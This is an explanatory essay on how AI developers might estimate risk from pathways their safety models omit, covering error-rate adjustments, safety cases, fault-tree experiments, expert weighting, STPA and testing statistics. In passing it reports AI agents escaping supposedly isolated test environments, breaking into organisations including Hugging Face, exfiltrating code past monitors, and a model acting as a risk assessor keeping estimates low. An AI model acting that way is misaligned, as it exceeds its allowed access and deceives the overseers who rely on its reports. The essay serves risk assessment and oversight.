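One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as easily lower the risk estimate as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that they are concerned with extremely small estimates, where almost any alternative value is higher. That reply doesn't apply to an estimate of 1%. If the true risk were 0.3% whenever the argument failed, the adjustment would reduce the total. A developer therefore needs a reason to expect a higher risk when its argument fails. A missing pathway is such a reason, but an exaggerated success rate for attackers would be a reason to expect a lower risk.

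A second objection is that the method might forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster and the two risks cancel out. Frontier AI developers cannot use this answer, because people have described plausible ways their systems could cause serious harm.

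### How often do arguments and calculations fail?

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is adequate. For example, 98% confidence in the theory, 90% in the model and 99% in the calculations gives about 87% confidence in the whole argument. If the risk is 10% when the argument is unsound, the invented system would have an adjusted risk of about 2.1% and would narrowly fail.

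They collected several measures of how often such work goes wrong:

| What researchers counted | Rate of errors |
|---|---|
| Retractions among biomedical papers | 0.006% |
| Estimated retractions if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Dose errors when hospitals give drugs | about 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
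| Spreadsheets in real use with errors | about 88% |

These rates differ because they measure different things. Journals retract papers only for serious flaws that somebody has noticed, so the retraction rate is a lower bound on serious error. The 11% consists largely of rounding and copying mistakes, many of which would not change a conclusion. A spreadsheet can also contain an error without giving a badly wrong answer. From the hospital data, Ord and colleagues infer that a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable.

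If one in a thousand arguments about AI risk were unsound, the adjustment would only raise the hypothetical developer's estimate from 1% to about 1.01%. Ord and colleagues say their method is most useful for very low estimates. At 1%, the adjustment matters only if AI risk models are far less reliable than a typical published calculation, which seems likely given how new they are.

Historical failures of models and theories are closer to the problem of missing pathways. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American weapon designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They could have found this omission by checking more reactions. In the 19th century, the physicist Lord Kelvin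 calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not allow for heat from radioactive decay, and he could not have found this omission by checking his work because nobody had discovered radioactivity.

An argument can also be flawed when its conclusion is right. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, an analysis put the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The safety case had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they found a risk below 1 in a trillion, lower than the original bound. The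 risk can therefore be very small even when the argument for safety is unsound, so a developer should not assume the worst whenever it finds a mistake.

### How confident could an AI developer be?

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to estimating this probability for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett and colleagues examine a small part of one, an argument that an AI system cannot cause unacceptable cyber risk. They distinguish the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. In their analogy, a forecaster may predict sunshine and add that such forecasts are right 95% of the time.

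The part they examined had seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). They expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for components that involve predictions, and a full safety case would have many more than seven components. If confidence in each of the seven were 95%, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. In the invented example, with a risk of 10% if the argument is unsound, 70% confidence in the argument gives an overall risk of 3.7%.

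This calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the components are independent and that the argument collapses if any of them fails. Barrett and colleagues note that developers could support one claim with several different arguments. But the July incidents suggest that very high confidence in individual components is hard to justify. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly assumed that their test environments were isolated. We can't calculate a failure rate from these two cases without knowing how many similar assumptions held.

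Analysts who use both methods could count the same omission twice, because a missing pathway is one way for an argument to be unsound. If the developer has already added a branch that brings its total to 3%, it should use Ord and colleagues' formula only for other flaws, such as faulty data or mistakes in the simulation.

### Why averaging several models doesn't fill the gap

When analysts disagree about how to model a risk, they can build several models and average the results, giving more weight to the ones they trust more. This helps when they are unsure how to represent a known pathway, but an average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs. Suppose three teams estimate the risk in the invented example at 0.8%, 1% and 1.2%, and all of them miss the fourth pathway. Any weighted average will be between 0.8% and 1.2%, while the true risk is about 2.5%. The developer might even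 become more confident in the estimate because the teams agree.

Averaging can hide a pathway that only one team found. If two teams report 1% and the third finds a pathway they missed and reports 2.5%, the equally weighted average is 1.5% and the system passes. The developer should instead check whether the third team's pathway is real and, if it is, add it to the other two models.

A weighted average of models effectively assumes that one of them is right, because the weights sum to one. To allow for an omission they all share, analysts would have to reserve some weight for "none of these" and estimate the risk in that case. This is Ord and colleagues' formula again, with P(not A) as the reserved weight.

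Teams that work from the same materials are likely to leave out the same things. Jackson and colleagues note that standard cybersecurity frameworks, including the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, describe attacks by people and don't account for AI systems that attack on their own initiative. Several teams could build quite different models from that catalogue and all miss a pathway like the one at Hugging Face.

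Extra arguments are more useful when they would fail for different reasons. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for its three layers of argument. Several theories imply that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. Any that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If both arguments failed, the continued existence of certain dense stars would still show that the black holes grew too slowly to matter. This last argument rests on observation, so it could hold even if physicists had missed something about how black holes behave. AI developers have no comparable evidence from billions of years of natural experiments.

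### Writing scenarios that nobody has described

Insurers face a similar problem with terrorism, where past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme asks them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One scenario, a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, specifies the street corner, time of day and wind direction. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for frontier AI.

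In each round, one group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do. An agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the new total, and commissions another story. Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can give a frightening but implausible story a low probability. The Treasury's exercise is only a partial precedent because it asks insurers mainly for losses, not for the probability of the attack.

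Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their estimate adds up only the first two groups. In the invented example's terms, each successful round moves a pathway from P_U to P_K, but the process never produces a value for P_U. If a writer thought of the missing 1.5% pathway and the underwriters priced it correctly, the modelled risk would rise to 2.5% and the system would fail. If nobody thought of it, the estimate would stay at 1%.

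Their mathematical results therefore compare the process with doing nothing, not with the true risk. Suppose the imagined scenarios carry expected losses of $100 million a year, and an analyst without the process would have noticed $40 million of that. The model puts the benefit at the other $60 million. It also assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which is doubtful for events that nobody has seen. Carpenter and colleagues present no empirical test.

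They acknowledge that writers may share blind spots or stay close to familiar stories, and that analysts who have been through many rounds may become overconfident about what is left. They also suggest keeping some scenarios private, because a misaligned AI system might favour harmful actions that people had not imagined. Deciding when to stop also depends on the missing probability, because another round is worthwhile only if the agency expects to find something important that nobody has yet described.

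## Can experts judge how much is missing?

Every method of adding a probability for unknown causes needs someone to judge how much the risk model leaves out. In the 1970s, psychologists began testing how well people make this judgment, using a more familiar failure than an AI catastrophe.

### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. One group of students saw a tree with six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

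People who noticed what was missing should have moved all of its probability to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, and those of a repeat of the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how much of the removed branches' probability each group moved.

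| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Correct share for "other" | Share they gave | Part of the removed probability they moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The first group of students behaved almost as if the missing branches did not exist. They gave "other" 14%, close to the 12.8% it would have received if they had scaled up the remaining branches to add to 100%. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, exactly what scaling up would produce.

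Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved two and a half times as much of the missing probability to "other" as the students did on the same tree. But the groups were small (13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one), and the mechanics still gave "other" only about half of what they should have.

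In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This matters more for a risk estimate than how people divide up the failures, because an incomplete list can lower their estimate of the total risk.

In the invented example, the omitted pathway accounts for about 60% of the total risk. Suppose experts see the developer's three pathways and judge what share of the risk lies elsewhere. If they gave "other" between 30% and 49% of its correct share, as the groups in the table did, they would estimate that share at 18% to 29%. Adjusting the modelled 1% for that share would give a total risk of 1.2% to 1.4%, and the system would pass.

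Doubling or tripling experts' estimates would not reliably correct for this, because the right factor ranged from 2 to more than 3 even in this one experiment. The researchers could calculate it only because other people had seen the full tree, and even that tree was an imperfect standard, since it was based on what people believed about cars rather than what garages found. Mechanics also knew every removed branch well, so the experiment shows how badly people allow for causes they would recognise immediately if named. They seem unlikely to do better with causes nobody has thought of.

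### Why do people move too little?

Fischhoff and colleagues interpreted the result as a case of "out of sight, out of mind". People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and a branch left off the page brings no examples to mind.

In *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this against two other explanations. One is ambiguity, meaning that people may remember a missing cause but file it under a branch that is still there, for example by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. The other is credibility, meaning that people may assume whoever drew the tree included everything important, so whatever was left out must be small.

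These explanations call for different remedies. If experts defer to a developer's risk model because it looks professional, an assessor could tell them that the model is known to be incomplete. If experts overlook missing pathways because none come to mind, a warning will do little, and they need prompts. Clearer definitions of each pathway would help only if the problem is ambiguity.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account, in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. Writing s(A) for the support for description A, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

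s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of a possibility, or "unpacking" it, tends to increase its support. "A software failure" may bring less to mind than "a software failure caused by a bad update, a full disk or an expired certificate", even though the longer description includes no additional failures. "All other problems" names none of its parts, so support theory predicts that people will give it too little support.

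In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen suggest a rival explanation, that a typical person starts by giving every listed possibility an equal probability and then adjusts too little. This explanation is less convenient because the error it predicts can go either way. With seven branches the starting point is 14% each, and with four it is 25%. The correct share for "other" in the pruned car trees was between 44% and 61%, so starting from 25% made the answers too low. If the correct share had been 5%, the same starting point would have made them too high.

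On this account, an expert's answer depends partly on how the form is designed. An expert who sees SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios and an "other" line would start from 10% for "other". If the modellers grouped the nine into three kinds of attack, the same expert would start from 25%. An assessor could check for this by giving differently grouped forms to different experts. If the estimates for "other" change with the number of lines, they are weak evidence of how much risk is missing.

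A recent replication of related work, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the finding that judgements depend on how the possibilities are divided, but reports that the effect depends more on context than expected. Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of two opposite outcomes add up to exactly 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the total can be higher or lower, depending on the question, and proposed an extended theory to allow for this. So nobody can correct an expert's figure for "other" just by assuming that it is too low by a standard amount.

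### Chains of steps and lists of routes

The same psychology affects forecasts of AI catastrophe, where the choice of what to break into parts can change the estimate severalfold. In the best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070, into six claims. He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

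| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful, unintended ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
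| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, but small, consistent errors in the step probabilities change it a lot. If every probability were ten percentage points higher (with the last capped at 100%), the product would be about 13%, and if every one were ten points lower, it would be under 2%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades, calls the main danger of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps make three mistakes that each lower the result: they judge later steps without really imagining that the earlier ones have happened, they are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, and they forget that the outcome could happen without some of the steps.

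His standard illustration is the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the path to the nomination into six stages, gave Trump about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise does not prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but the reasoning looks faulty. A candidate who had survived the first four stages would have shown himself much stronger than Silver had thought, and would deserve better than even odds at the fifth.

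The same mistakes could easily occur in a cyber risk model. Suppose the 0.5% pathway in the invented example has five steps, each with a probability of about 35%. If the analysts overlooked a second way of getting past each step, and the true probability of each is 45%, the pathway's probability is 1.8% instead of 0.5%. The total rises to about 2.3% and the system fails, even though the analysts' diagram includes every step and pathway.

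A good reason to break a story into steps is that vivid, detailed stories tend to sound more probable than they are. Multiplying the steps' probabilities forces a forecaster to notice how many things must happen for the story to come true. Carlsmith was also open about estimating only one kind of catastrophe. His six claims don't cover other routes, such as people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, so his 5% is an underestimate only if someone treats it as the total risk from AI.

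Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk far higher, would divide survival into steps instead of catastrophe. He argues that survival requires many things to go right: researchers have to solve the technical problem, the developer has to use the solution, and other developers must not undo the result. If there were six such requirements and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 26% and the chance of catastrophe 74%. Giving each of six steps towards catastrophe the same 80% chance would instead make the chance of catastrophe 26%. Neither calculation is more rigorous, and much of the difference between them comes from which outcome the forecaster chose to divide.

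Listing many separate routes to catastrophe can inflate the total in another way. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch of the car tree into two raised its perceived importance. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When the researchers asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three answers added up to 73%. Adding the answers for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes brought the total to 126%.

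Very small probabilities make this worse, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million. If a cautious expert habitually rounded tiny probabilities up and gave each of SaferAI's 560 candidate scenarios a 0.01% chance a year, the chance of at least one occurring would be more than 5%, and the invented system would fail because of the rounding.

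A forecaster can guard against both distortions by estimating the risk in more than one way. If they judge the whole risk at 3% but the probabilities of their steps multiply to 0.5%, at least one figure is wrong, and the most useful response is to look for routes that the steps exclude.

### Do any remedies work?

Warning people about overconfidence reduces it a little. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they should have been right at least 98% of the time, but they were right only about 78% of the time. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and a warning to match their odds to their knowledge. They gave such high odds for about a third of their answers, compared with more than half in the first group, and 83%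 of those answers were right.

Asking people to list what they do not know looks more promising. In *Known Unknowns* (2017), Walters, Fernbach and colleagues had people write down the missing information relevant to a question before rating their confidence in their answer. This reduced overconfidence substantially, and worked better than the usual advice to consider why the other answer might be right. It did not change confidence on topics where people had not been overconfident, which suggests that it did more than lower confidence in general.

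These were trivia questions with two possible answers, and answering them is very different from judging the share of risk that a model leaves out. An expert on AI misuse might write down that nobody has tested a system with a thousand agents at once, and so give more weight to "other", but cannot write down a gap that nobody has thought of.

Managers often use a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised it, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He was citing *Back to the Future* (1989), in which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington compared people's explanations of certain and uncertain events. But their experiments measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, and there was no way to tell whether those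 reasons were correct. The benefit also came from treating the event as certain, whether it was in the past or the future. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other ways of criticising it did, which is an improvement only if people had been too confident in the plan.

Cotra already knew about the July break-in, so she did not have to imagine it, but she still misjudged its scale and motive. A premortem may persuade a team that its list is incomplete without identifying what is missing.

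Researchers have tested weighting experts by their accuracy more thoroughly than either of these. In the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know, giving a range of values for each. Experts earn more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as it should, and if the ranges are narrow. The organisers then use those weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

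*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies that used this method. It used some of the known-answer questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. Weighting experts by performance scored higher than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combines accuracy with precision.

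The overall result is less encouraging for missing hazards. The weighted combinations did better because their ranges were much narrower, which made them about twice as informative by the study's measure, but they were somewhat less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones. That trade-off is good for estimating how fast a pollutant spreads, but poor if the worry is that everybody has left something out. The known-answer questions also test knowledge of things that people have already measured. An expert could earn a high weight with excellent estimates of ransomware frequency without ever having considered an AI agent that attacks a company to understand its own test.

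The weights do at least protect against the many experts who are confidently wrong about ordinary matters. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

### Can language models stand in for the experts?

Few people know both a field such as virology and what current AI systems can do, and their time is expensive. Jackson and colleagues report that many workshop participants therefore wanted to know whether language models could replace or assist these experts, despite concern that the approach was new and poorly tested. Good general forecasters could also substitute for experts, but it is unclear how well they would handle technical questions, such as how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack.

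Most evidence for simulated experts so far concerns whether their answers look reasonable. Jackson and colleagues cite work by Quarks and colleagues in which language models gave internally coherent estimates of cybersecurity risks that moved in plausible directions, and other work in which simulated estimates correlated strongly with human ones or with known values. Correlation is a weak test here, because one set of estimates can correlate perfectly with another and still be ten times lower throughout. In SaferAI's comparison on ransomware, the simulated experts expected much smaller increases in risk than the human experts did, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

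Capstick and colleagues had language models supply the starting beliefs for statistical models and then refine those beliefs using experts' comments. They tested this on well-defined prediction tasks, such as classifying patients, where data can show whether the starting beliefs were good. Selby and colleagues examined the same general idea and found that language models were biased towards situations well represented in their training data, that different models gave inconsistent answers, and that the results were hard to check without known answers.

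A bias towards well-documented situations is especially unhelpful when looking for missing hazards. If most published writing about cyberattacks describes human attackers, a language model trained on it will probably give too little weight to attacks that no human directs. Asking the model to answer as five different specialists changes the style and emphasis of its answers, and Selby and colleagues found that such personas improved them. But all five personas draw on the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different careers.

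This is still an inference from how the models learn. None of the studies that Jackson and colleagues discuss tested it by removing a branch from a risk model and measuring how much probability a language model moved to "other". The experiment would be cheap. Researchers would need fault trees for systems less familiar than the car, because the car example is very likely in the models' training data. They could prune these trees at random and run thousands of trials on several models. They could also test whether language models are better at naming the missing branches than at judging their combined probability. This matters because people can check a named pathway, whoever proposed it, but have to take a single figure for everything else on trust.

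Jackson and colleagues raise a further problem that applies to simulated experts but not to human ones. A simulated expert may be the same kind of system as the one being assessed, or even the same model. It would then share any gaps its developers have not noticed, and a sufficiently capable model that recognised the purpose of the questions might have an incentive to keep the estimate low.

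## Can searching and testing show how much remains unfound?

Experts tend to underestimate how much a list leaves out. Even the car mechanics gave the missing causes only about half the weight they should have. Assessors can rely less on such judgements if they search for hazards by a fixed procedure instead of waiting for them to come to mind. They can also estimate how many hazards remain unfound from the pattern of those they have found, much as a biologist estimates the number of fish in a lake from the share of a new catch that already carries tags.

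### Searching by procedure

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is an engineering method, common in aviation and the car industry, for finding hazards in the way people, teams and software control one another. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a scenario from a published safety case sketch. In the scenario, an AI company lets an agent it does not fully trust do research on the company's internal code. Monitoring software and human reviewers are supposed to stop the agent from sending the code to outsiders.

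The analysis has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, with an arrow for each command and feedback signal. Next they ask whether each command could lead to a hazard if it isn't given, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally they work out why each hazardous case might happen.

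Mylius's diagram includes the safety team's command to shut the agent down. By asking about timing, Mylius found that the team might give the command too late, after the agent has tried to steal code. Mylius then traced the delay to competitive pressure. Managers want an important project finished, the security staff lack the authority to overrule them, and the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough. No component breaks in this scenario, so an analyst who listed only component failures would miss it.

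In a similar case in June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a test run that had triggered an alert. OpenAI's account suggests that people misread the signs rather than giving in to commercial pressure, but an analyst working through the diagram would have had to consider a late shutdown whatever the cause.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the properties of the AI system instead of the people and software around it. They call these properties aspects and sort them into four categories: capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as biology; affordances, such as internet access; and impact domains, which are the parts of society or nature where harm would occur. Each category branches into narrower groups and finally into individual hazards.

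Assessors imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system succeeding at something nobody wants as well as harm from it failing at something people do want. They also look at aspects in combination. In one example, an AI system can plan a sophisticated attack only if it has all three of logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system.

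Combinations quickly become too numerous to check. A system with 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend covering the larger sets with a catalogue of known and imagined threats, but this again depends on what people happen to think of. The break-in at Hugging Face took one of these larger combinations, made up of impossible tasks, persistent agents and a way for the agents to communicate. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm.

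STPA has a similar limit, because it covers only the losses that analysts list and the controllers they include in the diagram. A fixed procedure ensures that they ask certain questions about everything in the diagram, but not that the diagram is complete. If it shows a single agent, for example, no step prompts the analyst to ask what a thousand agents might tell one another.

### What does a second search add?

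Using STPA, Mylius found several causes of failure that the safety-case sketch had not made explicit, including technical, human and organisational ones. This is weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and a careful second review by any method might have found more. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

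A Google pilot cited by Mylius is more informative because it involved a real system. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google itself judged in hindsight that knowing about them earlier would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents.

Published overviews of catastrophic AI risk show how much the results of a search can depend on who does it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveys about a dozen of these overviews and describes their coverage as "fairly subjective". One has four categories, including competition between developers and failures within organisations. Another has two, one for accidents and misuse and one for AI systems with the wrong goals. Some of the differences are only in the headings, since a broad category such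 as misuse can contain several narrower ones.

In a fair comparison, two teams would search the same AI system separately and then match their lists of hazards. Mylius proposes a similar pilot, in which one or two people at an AI company apply STPA to a single threat and compare their results with those from the company's current methods. If the company kept the two searches separate, it could also use the results to estimate how many hazards both had missed.

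### Estimating the remainder from the overlap

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 15 hazards are half of the total, so there are 30 hazards altogether:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Between them the teams found 25 different hazards, which leaves about 5 unfound. Biologists call this method capture–recapture.

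The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. With an overlap of 12 instead of 10, the total would be 25 and about 2 hazards would remain. With an overlap of 8, the total would be 37.5 and about 10 would remain. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same hazard. If one lists "the agent gets out of its test environment" and the other lists "the agent takes over an internal service", treating these as one hazard increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

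The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally hard to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI. Suppose there are 60 hazards, 30 of them familiar to people in the field and 30 that nobody in either team would think of. The teams could still produce lists of 20 and 15 with 10 in common, all from the familiar half. The estimate of 30 would be right for the familiar hazards but would miss all the others. Software inspections have a milder version of this problem. When only a few people inspect the same code or document for faults, the estimate tends to be too low because some faults are hard for everyone to spot.

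Teams with different specialisms can cause the opposite error. If the first team knew mostly about cyberattacks and the second mostly about biology, they might find only one hazard in common, and the formula would give a total of 300. It is probably best to use two teams with the same broad task but different training and sources. Two copies of one language model would be a poor choice because they would tend to miss the same hazards.

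Even a correct count of the missing pathways doesn't show how probable they are. In the invented example, suppose one team had found the pathways with probabilities of 0.5% and 0.3% a year, and another had found those with 0.5% and 0.2%. They share one pathway, so the estimated total is 2 × 2 / 1 = 4. The teams know of three, so the estimate correctly implies that one is missing. If the developer assumed that the missing pathway was about as likely as the average known one, it would add 0.33%, for a total of about 1.3%. The system would pass, but it should fail because the missing pathway's probability is actually 1.5%.

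### The chance that the next run shows something new

Random testing avoids part of this problem. If testers sample their runs at random from the uses people will make of a system, failures that are common in use will also be common in tests. The pattern of failures then gives information about how likely failures are, as well as how many there are.

Suppose testers run an AI system 1,000 times, each run shows at most one kind of failure, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new kind is

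12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

This is because one of the 1,000 runs would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 999 if it showed a kind of failure that appears in none of them. That is true of 12 runs, so about 1.2% of runs are surprises at this stage of testing.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on the Enigma codes in the Second World War. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software by treating testing like a wildlife survey, in which each kind of program behaviour is a species. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how testers can use the estimate even when they have found no security flaws.

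Good–Turing is attractive to AI developers because it estimates the probability that the next test run will reveal a new kind of failure, without requiring anyone to guess what that failure might be. It doesn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe within a year, and the new failure might be trivial, such as a new way of miscounting words. To estimate the chance of a severe failure, testers would need to have seen some severe failures exactly once, or use the chance of any new failure as a very loose upper limit.

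The estimate also depends on how people sort the failures. Suppose reviewers decided that the 12 kinds were 6 kinds that had each appeared twice. If no other kind had appeared exactly once, the estimate would fall from 1.2% to zero, although the system and the test results had not changed. Testers can sort crashes in ordinary software by the part of the code that failed, but a language model's behaviour has no equally natural categories. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation with coarser and finer categories, and distrust the result if it changes a lot.

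### How accurate are these estimates in software testing?

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Testers who have not yet found a bug can estimate the chance that the next test will show new behaviour by counting the pieces of code that have run in only one test. This approach treats an undiscovered bug as one kind of new behaviour, so the chance of seeing anything new is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug.

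*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found that the Good–Turing estimate was much too high for this purpose, because one test can run many pieces of code for the first time and the formula counts them all. In the paper's example, after 99 tests, four pieces of code have run exactly once, so the estimate is 4/99, or about 4%. The 100th test then enters a rarely used part of the program, and the number of such pieces jumps to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

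Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one piece of code seen in no other test. In the illustration, 3 of the 100 tests do, which gives an estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who waited for the Good–Turing estimate to fall below a set limit would have wasted about seven times as much time before stopping as one who used their method.

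The same correction matters for AI because a single long run by an agent can reveal several new kinds of failure. Good–Turing's error is at least conservative in this setting, so a developer would test for longer than necessary but would not wrongly conclude that little remained to find.

Estimates of how many things remain unfound tend instead to be too low. Testers often use formulas related to capture–recapture. One of them, Chao2, gives a total of 30.6 for the two teams above, almost the same as the simpler formula. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) tried seven such formulas on fuzzing data. In the tests where the true total was unknown, all seven gave totals that the testing tools later exceeded.

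Rare behaviours can be almost unlimited in number, so many can remain unfound even when testing is unlikely to reveal one soon. Liyanage and colleagues examined week-long tests of 32 widely used programs, which took about 117 years of computing time in all. On 31 of the programs, the tests were still reaching new code with no sign of a limit, although each further gain took far longer than the last. A thousand undiscovered behaviours with a one-in-a-billion chance each would together add only one in a million to the chance that the next test shows something new, and would barely affect the data.

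Analysing a program's code did not reliably show how much testing had left to find either. Liyanage and colleagues studied a tool that uses such analysis to list the functions that tests could reach. On most of the 138 programs they examined, tests had already reached more functions than the tool listed. These were ordinary programs with readable code, whereas nobody can work out a language model's possible behaviours from its design.

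*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan that may provide more evidence on accuracy by testing 12 formulas on artificial programs where the right answer is known. For real programs, it proposes changing the period over which testers group their results, for example from 15 minutes to an hour, which should make little difference to a reliable estimate. AI testers could run the same check by comparing estimates from results grouped by conversation, user or day.

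### When testing finds no failures

Tests for the most serious failures usually find none, which leaves no pattern to analyse but still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If the rate were 1% per run, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Testers who see no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, when no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs.

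This is a weak bound for rare events. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had an almost 99% chance of containing no break-in. Suppose the developer in the invented example expects people to use its system a million times a year, and any use might cause the catastrophe. To show by testing alone that the annual risk is below 2%, the developer would need about 150 million runs without a catastrophe.

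The runs must also be independent. If 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and each task gives the same result every time, they provide only as much evidence as 30 runs. The bound then rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

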